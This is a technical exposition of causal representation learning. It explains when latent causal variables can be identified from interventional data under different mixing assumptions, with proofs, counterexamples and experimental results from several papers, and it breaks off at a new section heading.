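Causally related variables, such as the heights of the two balls, often lack independent support, but an intervention can create it. A perfect intervention on Ball 2's height always creates independent support. A soft intervention also creates it if it weakens Ball 1's influence enough for Ball 2 to reach every height, whatever Ball 1's height.

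The guarantee is weaker than for do-interventions when the intervention instead makes the target's support independent of the supports of m other latent variables. The learner then looks for one output whose support is independent of those of m other outputs. That output depends on at most d − m latent variables, and the m other outputs depend on none of those variables. This isolates a single variable only when m = d − 1.

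In the chain Z₁ → Z₂ → Z₃, after a perfect intervention on Z₂, the range of Z₂ no longer depends on Z₁, but the range of Z₃ may still depend on Z₂. Here m = 1, and the learner may end up with Z₁ as one output and a mixture of Z₂ and Z₃ as the other.

### Why smooth mixing needs many fixed values

Without the polynomial assumption, reconstruction no longer guarantees an affine map, and a single do-intervention constrains the encoder only where the target has its fixed value. Suppose that both balls' heights range from 0.1 to 0.9 and that the environment fixes Ball 2's height, Z₂, at 0.5. Consider the output

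s = 0.5 + (Z₂ − 0.5)(1 + Z₁).

In every image of that environment, s equals 0.5, as required. For any given Z₁, s rises with Z₂, so a smooth decoder that also receives Z₁ can reconstruct every image. Outside that environment, however, s mixes the two heights.

A second environment that fixes Z₂ at 0.7 excludes this rival, because s would equal 0.7 + 0.2Z₁ there. Rivals that mix in Z₁ only between the fixed values remain possible. Ahuja and colleagues show that many fixed values make the recovery approximately correct. At each fixed value, the output does not respond to the other latent variables. If its second derivatives are at most L, its sensitivity to them is at most Lr at a distance r from the nearest fixed value. Halving the tolerated sensitivity therefore roughly doubles the number of environments needed per variable. The theorem also requires the other variables to keep their full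 range in each of these environments.

### Simulated polynomials and drawn balls

Ahuja and colleagues first tested the method on random polynomials of degree 2 and 3 that turned six or ten latent variables into 200 observed ones. The latent variables were either independent or followed a sparse or dense causal graph, and each was the target of one do-intervention. They scored the method by the mean correlation coefficient, which is the average strength of the correlation between each latent variable and the learned variable paired with it, on a scale from 0 to 100.

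With reconstruction alone, the scores were between 60 and 80. Using the do-interventions raised them to between 95 and 100. One configuration violates the theorem's assumption that the columns of G are linearly independent, because ten latent variables and degree 3 give 286 terms, more than the 200 observed variables. The scores there were still between 97 and 100.

When an ordinary neural network replaced the polynomial decoder, the scores for causally related variables fell to between 77 and 94. This test is more realistic because the form of the mixing is unknown in practice.

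The support method, which used only observational data, scored between 91 and 99 on independent variables with bounded ranges and between 85 and 97 on dependent ones with a rectangular support. It scored only between 58 and 68 on independent variables with unbounded ranges. Their support has no corners that mixing could remove, so almost any mixture of them can also take every combination of values.

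The second experiment used images of the two balls, and these images are not polynomial functions of the balls' coordinates. The learner received 20,000 ordinary images and 20,000 from do-interventions. The fixed values in the interventions were evenly spaced between 0.25 and 0.75, or 0.5 when there was only one. The table gives the scores for three relations between the balls.

| Fixed values per coordinate | Independent balls | Linear rule | Nonlinear rule |
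|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.2 | 42.7 | 34.9 |
| 3 | 72.2 | 73.9 | 65.2 |
| 5 | 88.3 | 83.6 | 77.2 |
| 7 | 88.1 | 85.5 | 81.9 |
| 9 | 87.5 | 84.8 | 81.1 |

The rise in scores from one to five values agrees with the theory. Another reason the scores in the first row are so low is that, for images, the learner fits a flexible nonlinear map to each coordinate's do-intervention data, and with one fixed value that map can satisfy the constraint by returning the same number for every image. The scores stop improving after five to seven values, well short of 100, so something other than the number of environments limits them, perhaps the autoencoder. The learner was also given more information than the theorem for polynomials requires, namely which images came from interventions on the same coordinate.

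### Separating only the variables that matter

Applications often don't need a variable to be isolated from all the others. *Disentangled Representation Learning in Non-Markovian Causal Systems* (Li, Pan and Bareinboim, 2024) describes clinicians who want to generate realistic brain recordings of epilepsy patients under different drugs. Sleep affects how well the drug works, and the drug affects seizures. If the learned drug variable also contains sleep, changing it will produce recordings that differ because of sleep. It may matter less if the learned variable also contains some of the seizure variable. Telling a goal feature from its proxy may likewise require separating only those two.

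Li, Pan and Bareinboim call a latent variable identifiable with respect to another if, in every model that fits the data, the learned version of the first does not depend on the second. This can hold in only one direction. For example, the learned sleep variable can depend on the drug even when the learned drug variable does not depend on sleep.

The mixing may be any smooth invertible function, and each environment may change any set of variables. The latent variables may also have hidden common causes, provided that these affect the observations only through the latent variables. But the learner must know the latent graph and all the intervention targets, and the environments must differ enough from one another.

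The chain Z₁ → Z₂ → Z₃ illustrates the method. Suppose environment k is a soft intervention on Z₃. The mixing function distorts probability densities by the same factor in all environments, so the factor cancels when the learner compares environment k with the observational one. The unchanged mechanisms of Z₁ and Z₂ cancel too:

log pₖ(x) − log p₀(x) = log pₖ(z₃ | z₂) − log p₀(z₃ | z₂).

The difference depends only on Z₂ and Z₃. A rival model must produce the same difference as a function Dₖ of its own variables ẑ₂ and ẑ₃. Changing z₁ alone leaves the difference unchanged, which gives

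0 = (∂Dₖ/∂ẑ₂)(∂ẑ₂/∂z₁) + (∂Dₖ/∂ẑ₃)(∂ẑ₃/∂z₁).

This is one equation for two unknowns, the sensitivities of ẑ₂ and ẑ₃ to z₁. A second, sufficiently different intervention on Z₃ provides another equation, and the two equations together force both sensitivities to be zero. Two soft interventions on Z₃, the last variable in the chain, therefore remove Z₁ from the learned variables ẑ₂ and ẑ₃, but they do not separate Z₂ from Z₃.

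Z₁ can be recovered without intervening on it. Adding a perfect intervention on Z₂ makes Z₁ independent of Z₂ and Z₃. The rival's ẑ₁ must then be independent of ẑ₂ and ẑ₃, which already depend only on Z₂ and Z₃, so ẑ₁ is a function of Z₁ alone.

Comparing two interventions can also remove the influence of a hidden common cause. In another of the paper's graphs, Z₁ causes Z₂, Z₃ causes Z₄, and a hidden factor influences both Z₂ and Z₃. Two different perfect interventions on Z₃ each cut it off from the hidden factor. Comparing them involves only the two new distributions of Z₃, so the learner can isolate Z₃ from the other three variables.

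Separating variables that appear in the same comparison usually takes more environments. If two variables are independent causes of a third, and only their mechanisms change, five environments are enough to separate the two causes from each other. The CRID algorithm applies such rules repeatedly and returns a map of which true variables may still appear in each learned one. Every separation it reports is correct, but there is no proof that it finds every possible separation.

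In simulations, the learned variables correlated with the true ones in the pattern CRID predicted. This test is indirect, because even a perfectly recovered effect would correlate with its cause. The experiments can only show that a learned variable correlates more with the true variable it is meant to recover than with those it should exclude.

### Variables that no environment changes alone

If every intervention changes several variables at once, the learner may recover only groups of variables. *On the Identifiability of Causal Abstractions* (Li, Kaba and Ravanbakhsh, 2025) determines which groups can be recovered from pairs of observations made before and after a random perfect intervention. The learner doesn't know the graph, the targets, or which pairs share a target. Brehmer and colleagues also used pairs, but required some interventions on each variable alone.

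In such a pair, every variable that is neither a target nor a descendant of one has exactly the same value before and after the intervention. If the mixing is smooth and the latent distributions are continuous, the learner can sort the pairs by what stayed the same. The paper gives an example with five variables and three possible interventions. Variable 5 causes 3, 3 causes 4, and none of these affects 1 or 2.

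| Targets | Variables that change | Variables that stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3, 4 | 1, 2, 5 |
| 3 and 4 | 3, 4 | 1, 2, 5 |
| 4 and 5 | 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2 |

Variables belong to the same group if they always change together. The groups here are {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5}. Variable 5 is in its own group, even though no intervention targets it alone, because it sometimes stays the same while 3 and 4 change.

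The learner also recovers a coarser graph, called a causal abstraction, with an arrow from one group to another wherever any member of the first causes any member of the second. Another theorem isolates variable 3, because it is the only target shared by the first two rows. Its new value is independent of everything in the earlier observation, whereas variable 4 sometimes keeps its old noise. This theorem does not establish how variable 3 connects to the rest of the graph.

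Li, Kaba and Ravanbakhsh leave the practical side open. They demonstrate learning only on a toy problem and do not claim a scalable method.

A recovered group has no fixed internal coordinates, which limits its use. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) prove that invertible changes of coordinates within each group, followed by a reordering of the coordinates, always preserve the meaning of an intervention on a group. Any other change of coordinates breaks at least one causal abstraction built on the groups.

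The counterexample has two groups with one binary variable each, X₁ and X₂. A new representation keeps Y₂ = X₂ but replaces X₁ with Y₁, which is 1 if exactly one of X₁ and X₂ is 1. X₁ can still be computed from Y₁ and Y₂, but setting X₁ to 0 now means copying the current value of Y₂ into Y₁, so the action no longer sets a variable to a constant. For the group {3, 4} above, the result implies that setting the whole group means the same thing in every model that fits, but setting one of its learned coordinates does not.

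### Concepts in place of causal variables

Some recent work asks which quantities can be recovered from the available environments, rather than trying to recover the causal variables themselves. *Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides a general framework for such questions. Each environment corresponds to a setting, which determines the distribution of the latent variables (here called concepts), and a shared mixing function maps the concepts to observations. As in the chain example, the main tool is the difference between log densities in two environments.

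In the paper's running example, environment e multiplies a common density q(z) by an exponential factor with weights λₑ and rescales the result:

pₑ(z) ∝ q(z) exp(λₑ · z).

If the mixing is smooth and invertible, comparing environment e with a reference environment 0 gives

log pₑ(x) − log p₀(x) = (λₑ − λ₀) · z + constant.

Suppose there are two concepts and the weights differ by (1, 2). The comparison then determines Z₁ + 2Z₂ up to a constant, and nothing else about the concepts. Adding a second environment whose weights differ in another direction determines both concepts up to an affine map, the same ambiguity that reconstruction leaves under polynomial mixing. With many concepts and few environments, the learner recovers only the part of the concept space in which the weights vary.

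The framework also covers predictions for environments that nobody has observed. Suppose environment A changes one set of mechanisms and environment B changes a different set, with no overlap. The log-density differences add up, so the distribution of observations under both changes together is

p_AB(x) = p_A(x) p_B(x) / p₀(x).

The prediction holds even if the latent variables are not identifiable, but it requires knowing that the two sets of targets do not overlap. All the environments must also allow the same range of latent values, since otherwise the ratios are undefined. This second requirement excludes do-interventions, so the framework does not cover the theorem at the start of this section.

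Recovering only a few concepts can greatly reduce the number of datasets needed. *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (2024) shows that about n + 2 datasets, collected under conditions on the concepts of interest, are enough to recover n concepts, however many latent variables there are. For five concepts in a system with 1,000 latent variables, this is about seven datasets, compared with about 1,000 for recovering every variable.

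The learner may not know how many concepts its environments can reveal. *Unsupervised learning of physical concepts via causal representation learning* (2026) derives this number from the data. In its model, each concept is a weighted sum of latent variables, and each environment favours certain values of the concepts, some more tightly than others. The density ratios between environments can then change only when a concept changes, so the number of concepts is the rank of the ratios' matrix of derivatives, which counts the independent directions in which they change. To recover the concepts up to order, scale and shift, the environments must vary the tightness for different concepts in linearly independent ways, and must also vary the favoured values in a way that the tightness alone does not explain.

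None of these methods shows which human concept a learned variable matches, even when the match is perfect. *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (2025) uses a small number of labelled examples to match learned variables to human concepts and to estimate the function that converts one into the other. Its linear estimator has guarantees for finite samples, but the guarantees for its more flexible estimator hold only as the number of labels grows without limit. In the paper's comparison, a neural network predicted the concepts slightly better but needed 100 times as much computing time.

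## Neural-network mixing with Gaussian latent variables

When the mixing is smooth, experimenters can use do-interventions to recover a latent variable only approximately, and only by fixing it at many different values. *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) proves that one perfect intervention per latent variable is enough for exact recovery if the latent variables are Gaussian and their causal equations are linear. Under these assumptions, the mixing can be almost any function, including a deep neural network, and experimenters don't need to know which variable each intervention targets.

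### Assumptions and theorems

The mixing function g must be invertible and differentiable, with a differentiable inverse. There must be at least as many observed variables as latent ones. Each environment changes the mechanism of exactly one latent variable, called the target. The change may affect the strengths of the arrows into the target, or the variance or mean of the target's noise. The theory of Squires and colleagues did not cover changes in the mean.

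Each latent variable must be the target of at least one environment, and several environments may share a target. The learner has to know which dataset is observational, although Buchholz and colleagues expect that a stronger proof could remove this requirement.

| | Interventions | What the data determine |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem 1 | All perfect | The latent variables and the mixing up to permutation and scaling, the graph, the targets and the size of each mean shift |
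| Theorem 2 | Soft or perfect, but none that changes only the noise of a variable with causes | The targets, and which variables are ancestors of which |
| Theorem 3 | Any single-node interventions of the kinds above | The latent variables up to an invertible linear map |

For a single dataset, the Gaussian assumption hardly restricts the data, because a flexible mixing function can turn Gaussian variables into nearly any distribution of images. The assumption becomes restrictive when there are several environments, since the same mixing function must generate the data in all of them.

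### From log-odds to a linear map

Write z = g⁻¹(x) for the latent values behind an observation x. As in the chain example of the previous section, the distortion caused by the mixing cancels when the learner compares log densities in environment k and the observational environment. The logarithm of a Gaussian density is quadratic, which leaves

log pₖ(x) − log p₀(x) = cₖ − ½ zᵀ(Θₖ − Θ₀)z,

plus a linear term if the intervention shifts the mean. Here Θₖ is the precision matrix of the latent variables, not of the observations. The left side is called the log-odds, because it gives the logarithm of the odds that x came from environment k if both datasets are equally large.

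As in the linear theory, Θₖ − Θ₀ has rank 1 if the target has no causes, and rank 2 if it has causes and the intervention changes more than its noise. The learner can no longer compute this rank from the precision matrices of the observations, because nonlinear mixing destroys their structure. But the pattern of the log-odds across observations still depends on the rank.

In the earlier two-variable example, with Z₂ = −Z₁ + ε₂, the log-odds are

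- constant − (3/2)Z₁² for the intervention on the cause, and
- constant + ½(Z₁ + Z₂)² − ½Z₂² for the perfect intervention on the effect.

In the first case, the points with equal log-odds form parallel lines. In the second, they form hyperbolas and two straight lines that cross. A smooth invertible mixing can bend these curves, but it cannot make parallel lines cross.

To prove Theorem 3, suppose that a rival model with latent variables ẑ = φ(z) fits all the data. Start with an environment whose target in the rival model, ẑ₁, has no causes, and ignore mean shifts. Since both models give the same log-odds, ẑ₁² must equal a quadratic form in the true variables plus a constant, after rescaling:

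ẑ₁² = Q(z) + α.

The left side takes exactly the non-negative values, so Q has no negative part and α is 0. Suppose Q were a sum of two independent squares, such as z₁² + z₂². Then the points with Q = 4 would form a circle on which ẑ₁ is always 2 or −2. Since ẑ₁ is continuous, it would have the same sign all around the circle. It would also have the same sign on every other circle, because it is zero only where Q is zero. But ẑ₁ must take both positive and negative values if φ is invertible. So Q is the square of a single weighted sum, and ẑ₁ is that sum, up to sign.

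The proof then proceeds through the rival's variables in causal order. Once the first m of them are known to be linear functions of z, the next environment gives an equation that is quadratic in those variables and the next one, ẑₘ₊₁. Completing the square reduces it to the equation just solved. If the term in ẑₘ₊₁² cancels, what remains is usually ẑₘ₊₁ times a linear function, and this again forces ẑₘ₊₁ to be linear. That happens in the two-variable example. If the rival has the same log-odds formulas and ẑ₁ = z₁, the second environment gives

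½z₁² + z₁ẑ₂ = ½z₁² + z₁z₂ + constant.

Setting z₁ = 0 shows that the constant is 0, so ẑ₂ = z₂. In the remaining case, the environment changes only a mean, and the log-odds are already linear.

All rivals are therefore linear transformations of the true latent variables. The learner can treat one rival's variables as observations with linear mixing, and the theory of Squires and colleagues then yields Theorems 1 and 2. Their theory does not include mean shifts, so the proof replaces an intervention that shifts only the mean with one that increases the noise variance by a corresponding amount.

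The proof would be much shorter with known targets and twice as many interventions. If two different perfect interventions are known to act on Zᵢ, and neither shifts the mean, the difference between their log-odds is a multiple of Zᵢ² plus a constant. That gives Zᵢ up to scale without the intermediate linear map. Theorem 1 shows that under Gaussian assumptions neither known targets nor a second intervention on each variable is necessary.

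### Which assumptions the result needs

Full recovery requires d interventions in the worst case, because even linear mixing requires that many. Recovery up to a linear map might need fewer, but Buchholz and colleagues show that d − 2 are not enough. For example, take d = 2, with two independent standard Gaussian variables and no interventions. Rotating every point around the centre by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre is a nonlinear transformation that leaves the distribution unchanged, so the data cannot determine the latent variables up to a linear map.

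It is an open question whether d − 1 interventions are enough to identify the latent variables up to a linear map. For two latent variables and two environments, a nonlinear alternative exists whenever one environment has larger variance than the other in every direction. Single-node interventions do not generally produce such a pair of environments, which Buchholz and colleagues take as weak evidence that d − 1 might be enough.

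The type of intervention also matters. Suppose that every environment changes only the mean or variance of one noise term, for example through a treatment that raises a quantity by a constant amount without changing how it depends on its causes. Theorem 3 still applies, but the data reveal nothing about the graph. If A holds the true arrow strengths and Ã those of any other graph without loops, the rival mixing function

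g̃ = g ∘ (I − A)⁻¹(I − Ã)

reproduces every dataset. The interventions act on the noise terms, so the learner can recover those terms but not the way they combine into causal variables.

Do-interventions fail for a different reason. Suppose the latent variables are two independent standard Gaussians, and one environment sets Z₁ to 0 while another sets Z₂ to 0. The latent points from these environments all lie on the two coordinate axes. A rival representation can then rearrange points within one quadrant, away from the axes, while preserving the observational Gaussian distribution. Neither intervention dataset contains any of the moved points. Perfect interventions avoid this problem because they leave the target random, so every region of the latent space contributes to the log-odds.

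The last counterexample drops the Gaussian assumption. In one model, Z₁ and Z₂ are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. In the other, Z₂ is the sum of Z₁ and independent noise, with both Z₁ and the noise uniform between −1 and 1. In each model, a perfect intervention on either variable makes that variable uniform between −3 and 3. The two models can produce the same data in all three environments, so even the existence of an arrow from Z₁ to Z₂ is not identifiable.

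The map between them sends (Z₁, Z₂) to (Z₁, Z₁ + Z₂) when Z₂ is between −1 and 1. Only the intervention on Z₂ produces values outside that strip, and there the map bends to keep the distribution in that environment uniform. Because uniform densities are flat, the log-odds between two datasets are constant wherever they overlap and lack the curvature that the Gaussian proof uses. The example depends on variables with a limited range, but Buchholz and colleagues conjecture that an unlimited range would not be enough for identifiability.

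### Learning by telling datasets apart

The log-odds are also easy to estimate by training a classifier to distinguish images in environment k from observational images. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the classifier will output exactly log pₖ(x) − log p₀(x). Buchholz and colleagues use this fact in their training method, which is a form of contrastive learning, meaning that it learns a representation by telling two kinds of data apart.

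A neural network turns each observation x into d numbers ẑ(x), the estimated latent variables. The final layer then computes the log-odds with the formula that holds for a perfect intervention on Zₖ:

ℓₖ(x) = αₖ − βₖẑₖ² + γₖẑₖ + (wₖ · ẑ)².

The terms with βₖ and γₖ represent the target's new variance and mean, and the last term represents its original mechanism. The classification loss for environment k is

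Lₖ = −½ Eₖ[log σ(ℓₖ(x))] − ½ E₀[log(1 − σ(ℓₖ(x)))],

where Eₖ and E₀ are averages over the two datasets and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) converts log-odds into a probability. This loss is large when the classifier confidently assigns an observation to the wrong dataset.

The vectors wₖ form the rows of a matrix W, whose off-diagonal entries represent the arrows of the graph. Call W without its diagonal W₀. The total loss adds two penalties:

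L = L₁ + … + L_d + τ₁(tr exp(W₀ ∘ W₀) − d) + τ₂‖W₀‖₁.

The first penalty squares every entry of W₀ and adds up the weights of all loops of arrows, so it is zero exactly when the graph has no loops. The second penalises the total strength of the arrows, which favours graphs with few arrows. Unlike an autoencoder, the method has no decoder and does not reconstruct the observations.

In the experiments, each variable was the target of exactly one environment. The method assumed this, so it could label each variable by its environment. The theorem allows environments to share a target, but this version of the method would require knowing which ones do.

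### Scores on synthetic data and images

The synthetic data came from random neural networks with three hidden layers. Each environment had 10,000 samples, and every intervention included a mean shift. The table gives mean correlation coefficients, here on a scale from 0 to 1. One comparison method is a variational autoencoder, which learns from reconstruction and favours independent Gaussian latent variables. The other is the linear algorithm of Squires and colleagues.

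| Latent variables | Observed variables | Contrastive method | Autoencoder | Linear algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 0.97 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 100 | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.17 |

The contrastive method also recovered most of the graph. In graphs with about 10 or 20 arrows, it made between 1.0 and 3.6 errors on average, counting a reversed arrow as two. This part of the test was easier because the method used the expected number of arrows to decide how many to keep. With five latent variables, every pair had an arrow, so only the directions were unknown.

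In simulated causal models, variance often grows along the causal order, and a method can exploit this to infer the causal directions. Buchholz and colleagues checked for this effect by giving all latent variables the same observational variance. The correlation scores barely changed, but with 10 latent and 20 observed variables, the graph errors rose from 3.6 to 9.6.

The latent variables for the images were again the coordinates of balls, and each intervention had 25,000 images. The last column shows how many errors a graph without any arrows would have.

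| Balls | Contrastive method | Autoencoder | Graph errors | Errors of an empty graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.19 | 1.4 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.31 | 2.0 | 18.6 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 11.0 | 37.2 |

The score for two balls is far higher than Ahuja and colleagues' scores with one do-intervention per coordinate, as the theory predicts. But the two experiments used different latent distributions, so the scores aren't a direct comparison of the methods.

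### An identifiable model that is hard to train

Buchholz and colleagues also repeated the linear simulation of Squires and colleagues, in which interventions change the variance but not the mean. The neural-network version of the contrastive method scored 0.05, compared with 0.90 for a version with a linear encoder and 0.83 for the algorithm of Squires and colleagues. Theorem 1 covers this case, so the neural network's low score came from training rather than a lack of information in the data.

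In a further test with nonlinear mixing and no mean shift, the network essentially learned the absolute value |Zᵢ| instead of Zᵢ. It lost only the sign, but |Zᵢ| and Zᵢ are uncorrelated when Zᵢ has a symmetric distribution, so the score makes the result look worse than it was.

A single latent variable Z is enough to explain the mistake. Without a mean shift, its log-odds are aZ² + c, which is the same for Z and −Z. For an observation with Z = 1, the loss is equally low at ẑ = 1 and ẑ = −1 and higher in between. Training moves each output towards the nearer minimum. If all the outputs start positive, they stay positive and end up at |Z|.

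The theorem rules out |Z| because it is neither Gaussian nor an invertible function of Z, but the loss enforces neither property. With several causally related variables, |Z| usually has a higher loss than the correct solution, because the last term of the log-odds contains products such as Z₁Z₂, whose sign cannot be recovered from |Z|. To get from |Z| to the correct solution, however, training would have to move many outputs across zero, which can raise the loss along the way.

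A mean shift helps because it moves the point of symmetry away from the centre of the data. For a variable without causes, the variances and shifts in the nonlinear experiments put this point at least 1.4 standard deviations from the centre, and usually much further. Most observations then lie on one side of the point, and the nearer minimum is the correct one. A linear encoder does not have this problem because it cannot compute an absolute value.

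### When the assumptions hold only approximately

Real data will not satisfy any of these assumptions exactly. Buchholz and Schölkopf (2024), in *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning*, show that arbitrarily small violations can make some identifiability theorems useless in practice. In the case of polynomial mixing, some non-polynomial mixing functions scramble the latent variables and still produce the same data. The theorem excludes these functions, but polynomials arbitrarily close to them produce almost the same data. Preferring low-degree polynomials helps only if the true mixing is simpler than these alternatives.

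Buchholz and Schölkopf illustrate the problem with two Gaussian latent variables and a mixing function made of many linear pieces, which approximates a rotation by an angle that depends on the distance from the centre. In theory, this mixing is identifiable up to a linear map. They initialised a variational autoencoder with the correct encoder and decoder, but after training it had learned a simple rotation of the data instead. The true mixing's advantage in fitting the data was too small to outweigh the network's bias toward simple functions.

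Theorem 3 allows every smooth invertible mixing function, so it does not depend on excluding rivals in this way. It restricts the latent variables instead, and Buchholz and colleagues leave its robustness to future work. They did test their method on non-Gaussian noise, with five latent and 20 observed variables. The score was 0.97 for Gaussian noise, 0.96 for uniform, 0.94 for Gumbel, 0.93 for Laplace and 0.89 for exponential. The number of graph errors was 1.8 for Gaussian noise and between 3.0 and 3.8 for the other types. The good result for uniform noise is compatible with the counterexample, which shows that a rival can exist but not that training will find it.

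A guarantee for approximate assumptions does exist for mixing functions that nearly preserve the distances between neighbouring points, as rolling up a sheet of paper does. Let Θ(g) measure how far the mixing departs from this property, averaged over the latent space. From all the models that fit the data, Buchholz and Schölkopf choose the one that comes closest to preserving local distances. Its latent variables satisfy

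ẑ = Az + b + h(z),

where A is a rotation and the average size of the error h is at most a constant times Θ(g). The proof relies on a theorem from the study of elastic materials, by which a deformation that is close to some rotation at every point is close to a single rotation overall. If the latent variables are also independent and suitably non-Gaussian, linear independent component analysis can then separate them. For small Θ(g), the mean correlation coefficient is at least 1 − CΘ(g)², so halving the departure cuts the guaranteed maximum loss to a quarter.

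This result uses no interventions. Its first step doesn't require independent latent variables, so Buchholz and Schölkopf suggest combining it with causal theorems for linear mixing. It would then replace Theorem 3. But the latent variables must have a bounded range, which excludes Gaussian ones, and the linear theorems would have to be robust to the remaining error h. Finding the model that best preserves distances is also a hard optimisation problem.

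*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) extends approximate identifiability guarantees to the intermediate layers of a broad class of networks, including autoencoders. It defines representations as nearly identifiable if they agree between trained models up to a chosen error tolerance. It distinguishes this from agreement with the true latent variables, which requires further assumptions about how the data are generated.

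Even when the assumptions hold exactly, a model that fits the data almost perfectly can have a representation that is far from correct. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves that, in a class of models that includes image classifiers, two models can come arbitrarily close to the best possible likelihood and still have entirely dissimilar representations. The paper also defines a stricter distance between distributions and proves that models close by this measure have similar representations, up to a linear map. In its experiments on synthetic data, wider networks were closer by this measure and had more similar representations.

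Noise in the mixing is another common violation. Theorem 1 extends to noise that is independent of the latent variables and added to the observations, because the learner can first remove its effect. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studies noise that depends on the latent variables. In its example, a patient's lung disease affects how deeply the patient breathes in for a chest X-ray, and both affect many parts of the image. If the disturbance is small enough, the latent variables can still be separated exactly from the noise. For larger disturbances, the paper bounds the error. These guarantees do not involve interventions either.

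Noise can greatly reduce performance in practice. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) report in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* that the contrastive method scored 0.89 on images from a noise-free simulator of an optical experiment but 0.29 on real camera images of the experiment. They attribute the drop to noise in the mixing.

*CausalVerse* (2025), a collection of realistic simulations, tests other methods on data that need not satisfy their assumptions. Every method's average correlation score on the image scenes was below 0.6. A method designed to recover groups of variables rather than single ones averaged only 0.43, although its R² (the share of variance explained) averaged 0.97. Its output contained nearly all the information about the latent variables but did not separate them.

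## Arbitrary mixing and mechanisms: what known targets add

Buchholz and colleagues could allow almost any mixing function because they restricted the latent variables to linear Gaussian models. Liang and colleagues drop this restriction. They allow the mixing to be any smooth invertible function and each mechanism to be any smooth conditional density that is positive for all real values. But they assume the learner knows the latent graph and the target of every environment, so it only has to recover the latent variables.

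Given observational data and one perfect intervention on each latent variable, all models that fit the data have the same latent variables, except that each variable may be rescaled, possibly nonlinearly. The order of the variables is also determined, because each learned variable corresponds to a known target. If the interventions are soft instead, a learned variable may still mix the true variable with its ancestors.

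### From density ratios to separate variables

The proof compares log densities, as in the chain example of Li, Pan and Bareinboim. Suppose that Z₁ causes Z₂, and let ẑ₁ and ẑ₂ be the latent variables of a rival model that fits all the data. Write p for the true densities, q for the rival's, and a tilde for a mechanism after an intervention. Comparing the environment that targets Z₁ with the observational one leaves only the mechanism that changed:

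log p̃₁(z₁) − log p₁(z₁) = log q̃₁(ẑ₁) − log q₁(ẑ₁).

The left side does not depend on z₂, so the right side cannot either. Differentiating with respect to z₂ gives

0 = [(log q̃₁)′(ẑ₁) − (log q₁)′(ẑ₁)] · ∂ẑ₁/∂z₂.

If the bracket is not zero, ẑ₁ does not respond to z₂, so it is a function of Z₁ alone.

For Z₂, the same comparison involves both variables because the observational mechanism of Z₂ depends on Z₁. This comparison does not limit how ẑ₂ depends on z₁, and after a soft intervention the argument gives no further constraint. After a perfect intervention, Z₂ has distribution p̃₂ for every value of Z₁, and the rival's ẑ₂ has distribution q̃₂ for every value of ẑ₁. For each fixed z₁, the map from z₂ to ẑ₂ must therefore turn p̃₂ into q̃₂. Only two smooth invertible maps of the real line do this, one increasing and one decreasing. The map cannot jump from one to the other as z₁ varies,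 so it is the same for every z₁, and ẑ₂ depends on Z₂ alone.

This last step would fail for angles. Suppose Z₁ and Z₂ are compass directions, Z₂ is Z₁ plus independent noise, and the intervention makes Z₂ uniform over the circle. A rival model with variables Z₁ and Z₂ − Z₁ and no arrow between them then fits all three datasets. Its variables are independent in the observational data, and they stay independent after the intervention because rotating a uniform distribution on a circle does not change it. The theorem does not cover this case because it assumes variables on a line.

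### Interventions that change too little

The bracket in the proof has to be nonzero almost everywhere. Liang and colleagues call this requirement interventional discrepancy:

∂ log p̃ᵢ/∂zᵢ ≠ ∂ log pᵢ/∂zᵢ for almost all values of Zᵢ and its causes.

The intervention must change the slope of the log density. Any two different Gaussian distributions of a single variable meet this requirement, but in general, changing the distribution somewhere is not enough.

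The counterexample has two independent variables, each with a density that is flat over a middle range and falls off on both sides. The interventions change how quickly the density falls off but leave it flat in the middle, so the joint density is constant within the same square in all three datasets. Inside a circle within that square, a rival can apply the same kind of distance-dependent rotation that left two standard Gaussians unchanged. This changes none of the three distributions, yet inside the circle each of the rival's variables mixes both true ones. The counterexample of Buchholz and colleagues, which uses uniform distributions, works for the same reason.

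### How much a known graph saves

Under linear mixing with an unknown graph, identifying the latent variables requires an intervention on each of them in the worst case. Liang and colleagues prove that knowing the graph does not lower this number. Suppose that Z₂ = Z₁ + noise and that no environment targets Z₂. A model that replaces Z₂ with Z₂ − Z₁/2 has the same graph, with an arrow half as strong, and fits every dataset equally well because the relation between Z₁ and Z₂ never changes.

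If the latent variables are independent and the learner knows it, the number of interventional datasets needed falls by one, to d − 1. The observational data already show the last variable varying independently of the others, which is all that a perfect intervention on it would achieve. The total is then d datasets, including the observational one, whereas an earlier theorem on independent latent variables, which did not use knowledge of the targets, required 2d + 1. For d datasets to be enough, the learner only has to know that each intervention changes exactly one variable and that no two change the same one. If it doesn't know which variable each intervention targets, it loses only the order of the variables.

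Extra soft interventions reduce the mixing with ancestors. In the chain Z₁ → Z₂ → Z₃, Liang and colleagues use six soft interventions on Z₃ to remove Z₁ from the learned versions of Z₂ and Z₃. Li, Pan and Bareinboim later achieve the same separation with two, because they use first derivatives of the log densities instead of the second derivatives used in the earlier proof.

The graph given to the learner can also include arrows that are missing from the true graph. The proof only requires that each mechanism depend on no variables other than its listed causes, so a graph with every arrow that the causal order permits should also work. The only thing the learner needs to know about the graph is therefore the order in which the targets can influence each other. If the learner also knows which distribution each intervention imposes on its target, it can recover the units of each variable too,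 but not the direction of its scale.

To test the theorem, Liang and colleagues trained normalizing flows, which are invertible neural networks with exactly computable likelihoods. The latent variables were linear and Gaussian, and the mixing was a neural network. Across ten random models, flows with the correct graph recovered the latent variables accurately. Flows that assumed a graph with no arrows did worse, and the gap widened as the causal influences grew stronger relative to the noise.

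### Two variables with hidden targets

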